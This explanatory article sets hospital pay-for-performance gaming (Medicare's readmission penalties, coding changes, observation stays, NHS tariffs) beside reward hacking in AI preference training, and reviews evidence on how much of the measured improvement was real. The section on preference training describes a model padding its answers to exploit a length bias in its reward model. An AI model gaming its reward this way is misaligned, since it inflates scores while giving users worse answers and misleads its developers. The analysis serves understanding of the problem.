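# Which reward designs resisted gaming in hospital pay-for-performance, and what they imply for training AI models

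## Hospital incentive schemes and AI reward training in outline

Pay-for-performance is payment that rises or falls with a provider's measured quality or results. Two large public buyers of hospital care have used it for years: Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Both pay hospitals a set price for each type of stay and have attached further money or pressure to scores such as readmissions, infections, deaths and waiting times. Hospitals have sometimes raised a score without making the improvement it is meant to show. This is called gaming, and it need not be illegal or even deliberate.

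Companies that build AI language models face a similar problem. They train a model to produce outputs that an automatic grader scores highly, and sometimes the model gets a high score in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Hospital payment schemes have a longer history of loopholes and rule changes to fix them, so designers of AI rewards might reasonably look there for ideas.

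### A fixed price per stay

Medicare pays most hospitals a price fixed in advance for each kind of stay, called a diagnosis-related group (DRG), regardless of what a particular stay cost them. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains the calculation. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, starts from a national base rate, which for fiscal year 2026 was $6,753 for operating costs plus $524 for capital. It adjusts the rate for local wages and multiplies it by the DRG's weight, a number that reflects how costly such patients usually are compared with all others. Teaching hospitals, hospitals with many poor patients and some rural hospitals get additional payments.

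The claim a hospital submits largely determines the DRG. It lists a principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses and up to 25 procedures. CMS splits most of the 346 base DRGs by severity, according to whether the patient also had a complication or an accompanying illness, for a total of 772 DRGs. Suppose a DRG has an invented weight of 1.0 for a patient with no such condition and 1.5 for a patient with a major one. Before any adjustment for wages, the operating payment is $6,753 for the first patient and about $10,130 for the second, so one more diagnosis on the claim adds almost $3,400. Upcoding means recording a diagnosis or severity that brings more payment, or a better score, than the patient's condition warrants.

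A hospital that treats a patient for less than the fixed price keeps the difference. This encourages hospitals to be thrifty, but also to shift part of the care elsewhere, and Medicare has rules against the more obvious ways of doing so. If a patient leaves at least a day earlier than is typical for the DRG and goes to another hospital, CMS pays the first hospital by the day instead of the full price. For certain DRGs, the same rule applies when the patient goes to a nursing facility or home health care. The fixed price also covers related outpatient services in the three days before admission, so the hospital cannot bill for them separately.

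### Medicare's three quality programmes

In addition to paying the DRG price, CMS runs three programmes that adjust hospitals' payments according to measured results. The estimates below are for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. They come from *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), a digest of that year's payment rule by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers.

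| Programme | What CMS scores | Money at stake | Estimated reach, fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) | Unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days | A cut of up to 3% of base operating payments | 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals lose money, together 0.48% of their payments |
| Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program | Infections and other harm during a stay | A 1% cut for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals | 721 of 2,891 hospitals |
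| Hospital Value-Based Purchasing | Deaths, complications, safety, patient surveys, spending | 2% of base operating payments, withheld and then redistributed | A pool of about $1.9 billion; 51.7% of 2,448 hospitals gain |

The HRRP can cut a hospital's payments but cannot raise them. The first cuts took effect in October 2012, according to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The programme covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery and planned hip or knee replacement, and will add sepsis in fiscal year 2030. For each condition or procedure, CMS divides the hospital's readmission rate by the rate expected for its patients. It then compares this ratio with the median for hospitals that have a similar share of Medicare patients who also have Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The percentage cut is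 what CMS paid for excess readmissions as a share of its payments for all stays, up to a maximum of 3%.

The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program, which dates from fiscal year 2015, penalizes hospitals by rank. Five of its six measures are infection rates that hospitals report to a national surveillance network, and the sixth combines several indicators of patient safety. CMS converts each result into a distance from the national average, limits extreme values, and takes a simple average of the six to produce a composite measure, a single score built from several indicators. Hospitals in the worst quarter lose the full 1%, however narrowly they fall into it, and the rest lose nothing. Because the penalty depends on rank, about the same number of hospitals lose money however much all of them improve.

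Value-Based Purchasing has no such cliff. On each measure, a hospital gets points for achievement or for improvement over an earlier period, whichever is higher, and a straight-line formula turns the total into a payment. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) describes the programme as budget-neutral, meaning that CMS pays out everything it withholds. Payments lag behind performance, so those in fiscal year 2028 depend on infections and patient surveys from calendar year 2026, and on deaths going back to July 2023.

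The three percentages apply to slightly different bases, so they do not add up exactly. A hospital that did as badly as possible on everything would lose about 6% of its Medicare inpatient payments.

### Risk adjustment

Some hospitals treat sicker patients, and sicker patients come back more often whatever the hospital does. Risk adjustment corrects a hospital's results for how sick its patients were, usually from recorded diagnoses. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of readmission at an average hospital, given age and recorded illnesses, and the sum of those chances is the expected number. In its simplest form the correction is:

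adjusted rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × national average rate

If 14 of a hospital's 100 patients return within 30 days and the national average is 15%, its raw readmission rate is slightly better than average. But if its patients were fairly healthy and the model predicted that only 10 would return, its ratio of actual to predicted readmissions is 14 ÷ 10 = 1.4. Its adjusted rate is then 1.4 × 15% = 21%, which is poor. A second hospital has 18 readmissions among 100 patients, but the model predicted 20. Its ratio is 0.9 and its adjusted rate is 13.5%, which is better than the first hospital's even though more of its patients returned.

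CMS's actual calculation divides a hospital's predicted rate by its expected rate, according to the Quality Reporting Center, which explains the programme to hospitals on CMS's behalf. The predicted rate comes from a model that combines the hospital's own record with the national pattern, so, as MedPAC points out, it is not the hospital's actual count. The fewer patients a hospital has, the closer its predicted rate is to the average. This protects small hospitals from a run of bad luck but also hides some real differences between them. The simple ratio is enough for following arguments about gaming.

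The larger weakness is that the hospital supplies the diagnoses on which the expected rate depends. CMS partly guards against this. In the new sepsis measure, for example, it leaves complications that arise during the stay out of the adjustment, because otherwise a hospital could earn credit for harm it had caused. But the claim separates these complications from conditions the patient already had on arrival only by a "present on admission" label, which the hospital also fills in.

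### Tariffs and targets in England

England pays on the same principle, using healthcare resource groups (HRGs) in place of DRGs. In the 2000s, the NHS began paying hospitals a national price for each HRG under a system called Payment by Results. The name is a little misleading, because hospitals earned more by treating more patients, whether or not those patients got better.

Prices began to depend on quality in 2010/11 with the first best practice tariffs, which NHS England's *2026/27 NHS Payment Scheme* (2026) describes. These tariffs usually set a base price for a treatment and a higher price for care that meets set criteria. For a patient of 60 or over with a broken hip, the hospital gets the higher price only if it meets all seven criteria, including surgery within 36 hours, an assessment by a specialist in old-age medicine within 72 hours and a physiotherapist's assessment by the day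 after surgery. Other tariffs set criteria for the hospital as a whole. For heart failure, a specialist must have seen at least 60% of the patients in the national audit, and the hospital must have sent that audit at least 70% of its eligible records.

Payment by Results gave way to a National Tariff and then to the current NHS Payment Scheme, which NHS England's *NHS provider payment mechanisms* (2026) describes. For most planned care, an NHS hospital still earns the full unit price for each treatment. For emergency care, volume now affects income much less. The hospital and its local purchaser agree a plan, and activity above or below the plan changes the payment by only 20% of its price. If the plan is worth £10 million, the hospital receives £10.2 million for £11 million of work and £9.8 million for £9 million of work. The hospital and purchaser must also agree what happens when activity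 is very far from the plan. A separate bonus scheme, Commissioning for Quality and Innovation (CQUIN), has been paused nationally since 2024/25, and the 1.25% of funding it carried now goes into hospitals' fixed payments.

Hospitals also face pressure from waiting-time targets, which national managers set and use to track each hospital trust's performance. The two best known are that 92% of patients should wait no more than 18 weeks from referral to treatment, and that 95% of patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments should wait no more than four hours. According to NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, the NHS last met the four-hour standard more than a decade ago. The current goals are to return to 92% of patients within 18 weeks by 2028/29, with an interim goal of 70% nationally in 2026/27, and to reach 85% within four hours in A&E by 2028/29. The A&E goal for 2025/26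 was 78%, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025). On planned care, the Health Foundation found that the NHS had reached its interim 18-week goal of 65% for March 2026 but missed four other key targets.

### How developers train a model on preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so AI developers estimate one from people's choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the methods. The standard one has two stages. In the first, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to a large set of these comparisons: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula,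 which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. If the gap is 3 points, the chance is 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

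In the second stage the model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed hard enough, the policy could end up writing strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting. What they maximise is:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. In one variant, an AI judge replaces the human raters. In another, direct preference optimisation, developers fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Here, "preference training" means training on comparisons, with or without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers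 often drop preferences and reward answers that pass an automatic check.

Reward hacking can result from this without anybody making an obvious mistake. Suppose raters usually prefer the longer of two answers because, among the answers they see, the longer one tends to contain more. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, which is reasonably accurate for those answers. Training then favours whatever raises the score, and padding an answer is easier than adding content. If a padded answer scores one point above the plain version, that amounts to a prediction that raters would prefer the padded one in 73% of comparisons. The policy shifts towards longer answers, including kinds that hardly appeared in the original comparisons. For these, length no longer indicates more content, so the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

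Wang and colleagues describe this as a gap between the true quality of an answer, which developers never observe, and the proxy reward, which is all that training can use. They also cite a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when raising the proxy lowers true quality. A model that improves its answers slightly but also pads them heavily might not meet that definition, though its score would still overstate the improvement.

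### The shared problem and the four responses

Hospital incentive schemes and AI reward training both reward a measure that only partly tracks the goal. Economists had described this problem in hospitals before Medicare's present programmes existed. *An Environmental Scan of Pay for Performance in the Hospital Setting*, a review for the US health department by Damberg, Sorbero and colleagues, drew on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's theory of multitasking. A hospital produces many things, including prompt diagnosis, safe handovers to other carers and comfort for families, but a payment scheme typically measures only a small part of this work. If that part carries a large reward, the rest may suffer. AI researchers usually cite Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

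The pressure on hospitals is weaker, however. A hospital has a few per cent of its Medicare income at stake, learns its results years later, and employs people who would mostly want to treat patients well even if nobody measured anything. In the second stage of preference training, the algorithm optimizes only the reward and the drift penalty, and each answer is scored immediately.

A hospital can respond to a score by treating patients better, recording their cases differently, moving them to a category that isn't counted, or choosing different patients. A hospital with 14 readmissions when the model predicted 10 can lower its ratio from 1.4 to 1.0 in any of these ways.

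To *treat better*, the hospital can check medicines before discharge, teach patients what to watch for and book an early follow-up visit. If 10 patients then come back instead of 14, the ratio is 10 ÷ 10.

The hospital can *record differently* by having its coders search the notes for every accompanying illness. The patients now look sicker on paper, so the expected number rises from 10 to 14 and the ratio falls from 14 ÷ 10 to 14 ÷ 14, although no patient is better off. This isn't upcoding if the illnesses were real and the coders had been missing them. In that case, the old ratio was unfair to the hospital and the new one is more accurate.

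The hospital can *move patients to an uncounted category* by keeping 4 of the 14 returning patients under observation. An observation stay is hospital care, often on the same wards as inpatient care, that the hospital bills to Medicare as outpatient care. CMS does not count it as a readmission, so the official count drops to 10. A short period of observation may be the right care for some patients, so this response is hard to judge from the count alone.

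The hospital can *choose different patients* by avoiding people who are riskier than their recorded diagnoses suggest, perhaps because they live alone or cannot afford their medicines. Suppose there are 10 such patients, each with a 10% chance of readmission according to the model, and 5 come back. Without them, the hospital has 90 patients, with 9 readmissions and 9 expected, so the ratio is again 1.0. Damberg and colleagues list reduced access for more difficult patients as a possible unintended consequence of pay-for-performance.

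Medicare pays a daily rate for early transfers, which makes moving patients less profitable. When NHS England raised the price of certain operations done without an overnight stay, it gave some outpatient versions the same higher price so that hospitals would not relabel outpatients as day cases. Rules that discourage one response can also make another more attractive, as risk adjustment does. It removes much of the gain from choosing healthier patients, because they lower the expected number as well as the actual one. But it does this by counting every recorded diagnosis towards the score, which gives hospitals a reason to change how they record diagnoses.

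## Telling real improvement from a better-looking score

Readmissions fell after Congress created the HRRP in March 2010, and for several years the programme looked like a success. *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) cites an early study in which the readmission rate for the programme's first three conditions, heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Readmissions also fell most for the hospitals and conditions that could incur penalties, as one would expect if the penalties worked.

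But a risk-adjusted rate also falls when records make patients look sicker than they are. Several teams have tried to separate this effect from real improvement using much the same Medicare claims, and they still disagree about how much the programme achieved.

### A longer claim form

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) compared 3,259 hospitals in the HRRP with 1,115 hospitals outside it, using 6,302,389 admissions from 2008 to 2014. They attributed 63% of the reported fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. The number of secondary diagnoses rose 39% at HRRP hospitals and 20% at the others.

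This looks like gaming, since the hospitals with more reason to record illnesses recorded more of them. But the Michigan researchers said it was hard to know how much of the increase came from manipulation and how much from sicker patients. One of them, Andrew Ryan, said HRRP hospitals might also have been catching up after recording too few illnesses before the programme.

*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found a more mundane explanation in the format of Medicare claims. Until 2011, a claim had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth code for the external cause of an injury. CMS then moved hospitals to a new electronic format with room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most the old format allowed. In January 2011, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

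Longer lists of illnesses raise the expected number of readmissions. If 20 patients are readmitted both before and after the lists grow, but the expected number rises from 20 to 21, an adjusted rate of 20% falls to about 19% even though care has not changed.

To measure the real effect, Ody and colleagues took 7,049,806 admissions for the three conditions at 3,350 hospitals and calculated each patient's risk twice, first using every diagnosis on the previous year's claims and then using only the first nine on each claim. The two risk-adjusted readmission rates were nearly identical until December 2010 and then separated within a few months. The table gives the yearly change in each rate, in percentage points.

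| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010, before the HRRP | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012, HRRP announced but no penalties yet | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014, penalties in force | −0.44 | −0.56 |

Readmissions were already falling slowly before the announcement, so the relevant measure is how much faster they fell afterward. Counting all diagnoses, the decline sped up by 1.22 − 0.18 = 1.04 points a year. Counting only nine, it sped up by 0.71 − 0.17 = 0.54 points a year, so the longer form accounts for 48% of the apparent acceleration. Over the two and a half years of the middle period, the extra fall was 0.54 × 2.5 = 1.35 points with nine diagnoses, compared with 2.6 points with all of them.

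The method assumes that the first nine diagnoses on a long claim are roughly the ones a hospital would have listed on a short one. Nobody can check this directly, but it is reasonable because hospitals put the diagnoses that most affected risk near the top both before and after the change.

### Whether the remaining fall was due to the penalties

A fall of 1.35 points would still be worth having, but the penalties may not have caused it. Ody and colleagues found that readmissions also fell in two groups that the HRRP did not target. One was patients with the same three conditions at critical access hospitals, which are small, mostly rural and exempt from the programme. The other was patients with other conditions at ordinary hospitals.

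Over the 30 months, the targeted group's readmission rate fell only 0.18 percentage points more than the rate at exempt hospitals, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. It fell 0.54 points more than the rate for the other conditions, which was significant, but that result depends on measuring the change in percentage points. About 20.5% of targeted patients were being readmitted when the HRRP became law, more than in either comparison group. If some general change cuts every readmission rate by a tenth, a 20% rate falls by 2 points and a 14% rate by only 1.4, and the difference looks like an effect of the penalties. When Ody and colleagues compared percentage changes instead, the gap with the other conditions shrank to about 0.25 points and was no longer significant.

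They concluded that the HRRP either had no effect on readmissions or reduced them across the whole system, by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated. Within a hospital, the effect could plausibly spread, since better discharge planning for heart failure patients could easily benefit other patients. An effect on exempt hospitals is harder to explain, because they could not be penalized. However, the comparison with exempt hospitals is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Its margin of error includes an extra fall of 0.41 points a year, or about one point over the 30 months.

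Other researchers compared hospitals that received penalties with hospitals that did not. This comparison can overstate the effect of penalties because of regression to the mean: some hospitals are penalized after an unlucky run and would have improved anyway. Joshi and colleagues, whose work Ody and Cutler review, estimated that this explains 74% to 86% of the greater improvement at penalized hospitals, leaving about 0.35 points unexplained.

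Atul Gupta's *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021) is more favourable to the programme. Gupta attributed two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty, with quality improvement accounting for about half. To avoid being misled by unlucky runs, he predicted each hospital's risk of a penalty from its patients and results in 2006–07, well before the law. According to Ody and Cutler, an earlier version of his study estimated the effect at about 1 percentage point.

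Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, dispute this. Their year-by-year analysis found that readmissions at hospitals with high rates in 2006–07 were already trending differently from those at other hospitals up to three years before the penalties, at least for heart attack and heart failure. They also doubt the size of the effects found by simpler comparisons of penalized and unpenalized hospitals. Some of these effects implied a 10% drop in readmissions, which would require hospitals to prevent 37% of preventable readmissions if 27% of all readmissions are preventable, or nearly all of them if 11% are, as MedPAC estimates.

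Ziedan and Kaestner's own test relies on how the penalty is calculated. A hospital pays no penalty while its ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1 or less, and above 1 the penalty grows with the ratio. If larger penalties make hospitals try harder, a graph of later readmissions against the ratio should bend at 1. They found little sign of a bend. The test avoids most of the problems with comparison groups, but it would not detect any effort that all hospitals made because they feared a penalty.

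The true effect is probably between zero and one percentage point. Ody and Cutler judged, before Ziedan and Kaestner's paper, that the programme probably had a small favourable effect.

### Why the extra diagnoses were probably not gaming

The timing is the best evidence that hospitals weren't searching the notes for extra illnesses. The number of recorded diagnoses jumped between November 2010 and January 2011, but the share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly changed. If hospitals had been searching the notes, they would presumably have found extra illnesses for those patients as well.

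In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) examined almost 48 million hospital stays and found that the average number of distinct illnesses on a claim jumped by about 18% on 1 January 2011. The increase was 17.7% for the conditions the HRRP targeted and 17.9% for all others, so the program's penalties do not seem to have caused it. The result held up when the researchers also checked patients' ages, which a new claim format could not affect.

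Ibrahim found that diagnoses rose almost twice as fast at HRRP hospitals. Ody and colleagues point out that these hospitals' patients had more diagnoses to begin with, so the old limit had cut off more of their diagnoses and lifting it raised their count more.

The HRRP's design also makes this kind of gaming difficult. Its risk score uses age, sex and the diagnoses on a patient's inpatient and outpatient claims from the 12 months before the admission. It excludes many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the current stay, so adding a diagnosis to that claim can raise the DRG payment but often doesn't improve the readmission score. To improve that score, the hospital would have had to record more diagnoses during the previous year, before it knew which patients would be admitted with a targeted condition. Some of the earlier claims would also come from other hospitals and clinics,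 which it doesn't control.

This doesn't make manipulation impossible. A hospital that recorded every possible illness for every patient would eventually benefit, particularly if the same patients kept returning. The delay also doesn't help against a change that lengthens every hospital's claims at once. Such a change distorts studies of the programme more than it distorts the penalties, because CMS compares hospitals with one another and a uniform increase leaves their order the same. But the 2011 increase was not perfectly uniform. Sukul and colleagues found that it was greatest at large hospitals, which may have gained a little relative to small ones.

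### Inflated coding and fuller coding

When a hospital records more illnesses because doing so raises its payments, the extra ones may be false, or they may be real but previously not worth the clerical work. *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?* (Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, 2019) calls the first case bill inflation, defined as any coding that a sufficiently thorough audit would reverse, and the second costly coding. Audits and fines discourage inflation, but hospitals that leave out real illnesses need simpler rules or better software.

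Real improvement and a better-looking score are hard to tell apart because more money encourages both. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied Medicare claims from 2005 to 2009, which span a reform of the DRG system in late 2007. Before the reform, hospitals used the higher-paying code for a diagnosis more often when the gap between the higher and lower payment widened. They may have been inflating the codes, or taking more care over paperwork that now paid better. After the reform, a wider gap no longer had this effect.

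The reform itself provided a better test. Before it, a chronic disease was usually enough for the higher payment, but afterward hospitals generally had to document an acute illness. Based on 2006 patients, the share of admissions that qualified would have dropped from 77.7% to 40.3%. Electronic records make detailed documentation cheaper, so if cost was the obstacle, hospitals that already had them should have coped better. Their use of the higher codes rose by 1.64 percentage points relative to other hospitals. The increase came entirely from non-surgical patients, while the figure for surgical patients fell by 2.03 points. This fits the cost explanation because surgeons use electronic records less, whereas a hospital that only wanted to inflate its bills would have had no obvious reason to exclude surgical patients.

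The most persuasive test involves diagnoses that reduce a hospital's revenue. In late 2008, Medicare began penalizing hospitals for certain complications acquired during a stay, such as urinary infections from catheters. A hospital using electronic records to inflate its bills would be expected to leave these complications off the claim or label them present on admission. Instead, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of them as acquired during the stay, and lost revenue as a result.

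This is good evidence that making documentation easier leads to fuller records. It isn't evidence that hospitals report everything honestly, since it compares one group of hospitals with another, and hospitals have misreported infections. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also note earlier studies that found bill inflation. Even accurate coding can be expensive. They estimate that Medicare would have paid an extra $1.04 billion a year if every hospital had behaved like the early adopters of electronic records.

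Another test is whether the new diagnoses help predict readmission. Sukul and colleagues used the C statistic, which is the chance that a model gives a patient who was readmitted a higher risk than one who was not; a coin toss would score 50%. Before 2011, adding the recorded illnesses to a basic model raised its score by 3.8 points, from 60.9% to 64.7%, and with the longer claims the gain was 4.7 points. The additional diagnoses therefore added a little information, which is about what one would expect if they were real but minor, whereas invented illnesses should have added almost none.

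They also found that when hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, the hospitals began to record more illnesses for patients with HRRP conditions and slightly fewer for everyone else. The claim format can't explain that difference. Perhaps hospitals focused their documentation where it affected a score, though the illnesses could still have been genuine.

Even if the new diagnoses are accurate, the change from the old score to the new one overstates the improvement.

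### The dispute over deaths

Hospitals could also reduce readmissions by turning away patients who need to be admitted, and some of those patients would die. Deaths are a useful check because a hospital cannot recode them as something else, but researchers who counted them reached opposite conclusions.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) examined 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. It compared deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital across four periods: two before the HRRP, one after its announcement and one after the penalties began. For heart failure, the death rate rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and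 0.44 points. The acceleration was statistically significant for both conditions. Deaths after heart attacks fell when the programme was announced and did not change significantly when the penalties began.

A 2018 study by a different Gupta, with Allen and colleagues, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality*, found a similar pattern for heart failure. It used a clinical registry of 115,245 patients, which allowed more detailed risk adjustment than claims data do. Between the years before the HRRP and the penalty years, 30-day readmissions fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while 30-day deaths rose from 7.2% to 8.6% and deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

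On the other side, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found no change of direction in deaths after discharge at the announcement or the first penalties. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had been rising since 2007. The rise steepened after the announcement, from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points a month, but the change was small enough to be chance. For pneumonia, the earlier rise stopped for a while. The two sides are fairly close on heart failure but conflict on pneumonia.

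Much of the conflict comes from leaving out people who died in hospital. Khera and colleagues' pneumonia figures, which are not risk-adjusted, show deaths in hospital falling from 5.3% in 2006 to 4.0% in 2014, and deaths in the 30 days after discharge rising from 7.6% to 8.6%. The death rate across the hospital stay and those 30 days remained about 13.2%. As Atul Gupta explains in Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, if hospitals save more of their sickest patients, more very sick people go home, and deaths after discharge can rise even though care has improved. Wadhera and colleagues themselves found no significant increase for any of the three conditions when they counted deaths within 45 days of *admission*.

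The heart failure results are less reassuring. The combined death rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, so deaths did not simply shift from before discharge to after it. Wadhera and colleagues also found that the increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as would happen if hospitals were refusing to readmit them. But growing use of hospice care would produce the same pattern, and MedPAC found that the share of heart failure patients discharged to hospice rose by 1.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2017. Heart failure admissions also fell, from 18.0 per 1,000 Medicare patients in 2010 to 16.4 in 2017. If hospitals were admitting fewer of the milder cases, the patients they did admit would have been sicker on average.

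MedPAC concluded that the HRRP had reduced readmissions without raising mortality. Gupta found no meaningful effect on deaths from heart failure or pneumonia, and a fall of about 0.45 points in 30-day deaths after heart attacks. Ziedan and Kaestner object to his method, which makes the heart attack result less certain. On balance, harm from the HRRP looks unlikely for pneumonia and unproven for heart failure.

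### A procedure for checking a better score

1. **Freeze the adjustment.** Recalculate the old and new scores with the same risk model and the same amount of information about each patient. The choice of information matters. Tsugawa and colleagues, whom Ody and Cutler also review, tried three ways of handling the longer claims. Using all 24 secondary diagnoses made patients seem to become sicker in 2011, and picking eight at random made them seem healthier. Taking the first eight worked best. Another break is coming: from fiscal year 2027 the readmission measures include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, and cover two years instead of three, according to ACDIS's *FY 2026 IPPS final rule released*. Anyone comparing results across that date should use traditional Medicare patients only, over periods of equal length.

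2. **Watch an outcome that the hospital does not record.** Deaths are the obvious choice, but check who is in the group. In 2016, new coding instructions moved many patients with both pneumonia and chronic lung disease from the first category to the second. Recorded death rates then went up in both categories, although MedPAC found that the rate for the two together fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%. The likely reason is that the patients who moved were at lower risk than other pneumonia patients but at higher risk than other lung disease patients. Allow time for the outcome to happen, too. MedPAC once reported that raw readmissions had fallen from 16.7% to 15.0%, then found that it had missed patients who returned after the end of the final year. The correct figure was 15.6%.

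3. **Compare units under different incentives.** Hospitals or conditions outside the scheme show what might have happened without it, provided that they were on the same path beforehand. Joshi and colleagues tested this by pretending that the HRRP had started three years early. Hospitals with high readmissions "responded" to the imaginary penalties, which showed that the comparison was unreliable. It is also worth measuring changes both in percentage points and as a percentage of the starting rate, since a result that appears in only one of them may just reflect different starting points.

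4. **Look for contradictions between linked measures.** Readmissions may fall while observation stays rise, for instance, or patients may appear much sicker on paper without being any older or needing more care afterwards. After 2014, heart failure patients' raw readmission rate stayed between 21.3% and 21.6%, while the risk-adjusted rates for HRRP conditions generally kept falling. Either hospitals were doing better with sicker patients or they were recording more illnesses. MedPAC looked for signs of sickness that don't depend on diagnosis codes and found that the share of heart failure patients going home without home health care had dropped from 49.1% in 2010 to 45.1% in 2017. Their average age had risen only from 80.5 to 80.8. It concluded that some of the increase in severity was real and some was coding, and that it could not say exactly how much was which.

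## Choosing what to count: readmissions, observation stays and waiting lists

A readmission rate can be accurate and fairly adjusted and still mislead if it leaves out some of the ways patients return to hospital. The HRRP doesn't count observation stays, which may differ from inpatient stays only in the doctor's order and the bill.

When a measure omits a close substitute for what it counts, whoever controls the label can improve the score by relabeling. Hospitals decide whether to label a stay as an admission or as observation, so the HRRP gave them a clear incentive to choose observation. It is hard to establish whether they acted on it, because observation stays were also increasing for other reasons.

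### How much the official count misses

The HRRP ignores observation stays, both as first stays and as returns. A patient whose first stay was for observation never enters the measure, so a return within the next 30 days doesn't count as a readmission.

Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021) measured the gap in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations*, using all traditional Medicare claims for 2014. They found 876,033 returns to hospital within 30 days among patients with four HRRP conditions, of which the programme missed 155,553, or 18%. In many of the missed cases the uncounted stay was the first one, so 18% is not the share of returns that were observation stays. Of the pairs of stays involving observation, 53% were an inpatient stay followed by observation, 34% were the reverse, and 13% were both observation. Across all diagnoses, the official method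 missed 23% of returns.

The two omissions can move a hospital's score in opposite directions. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 patients return. If the hospital puts four of those 20 under observation, its raw rate falls from 20% to 16%. If it instead uses observation for 10 of the original stays, it will probably pick milder cases, of whom perhaps one would have come back. That leaves 19 returns among 90 patients, and the rate rises to 21%, though risk adjustment would offset some of the rise. A hospital trying to game the programme would therefore use observation mainly for returning patients, while a general shift of mild cases into observation could make it look worse.

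### The search for deliberate relabelling

Zuckerman, Sheingold and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, reported the early fall in readmissions that made the program look like a success. They also found that the share of patients who returned for observation rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, but concluded that this did not explain the fall. In a letter to the same journal, *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) questioned how the two changes could be unrelated when readmissions had dropped by 3.7 percentage points and observation had risen by 2.1. On those figures, the rise in observation could account for more than half of the fall in readmissions.

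The timing supports Zuckerman and colleagues. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell fastest in the 30 months after the law passed, by about 0.10 percentage points a month, or 3.1 points in all. Observation stays rose by 0.025 points a month over the same period, but they had already been rising by 0.020 before the law. The extra 0.005 points a month adds up to 0.15 points, far too little to explain a 3.1-point drop, even after allowing for the half of the acceleration in the readmissions decline that came from the longer claim form. Hospitals that cut readmissions more also did not tend to increase observation more. The correlation between the two changes was −0.03.

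For conditions without penalties, the readmission rate fell by 2.2 points while the rate of observation stays rose by 1.7, so the apparent offset was even larger where hospitals had no penalty to avoid. This weakens the case for blaming the HRRP, but it doesn't make the readmission rate a better measure of how often patients come back.

A more direct test uses the programme's 30-day limit. Patients who return on day 30 should be much like those who return on day 31, but only the former can count against the hospital. If hospitals were using observation to escape penalties, its use should drop just after the cutoff. *The Effect Of The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Albritton, Belnap and Savitz, 2018) applied this test, called regression discontinuity, to heart failure and found no overall effect. At hospitals that had escaped penalties, however, the use of observation was 5.4% higher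 just before the cutoff than just after it.

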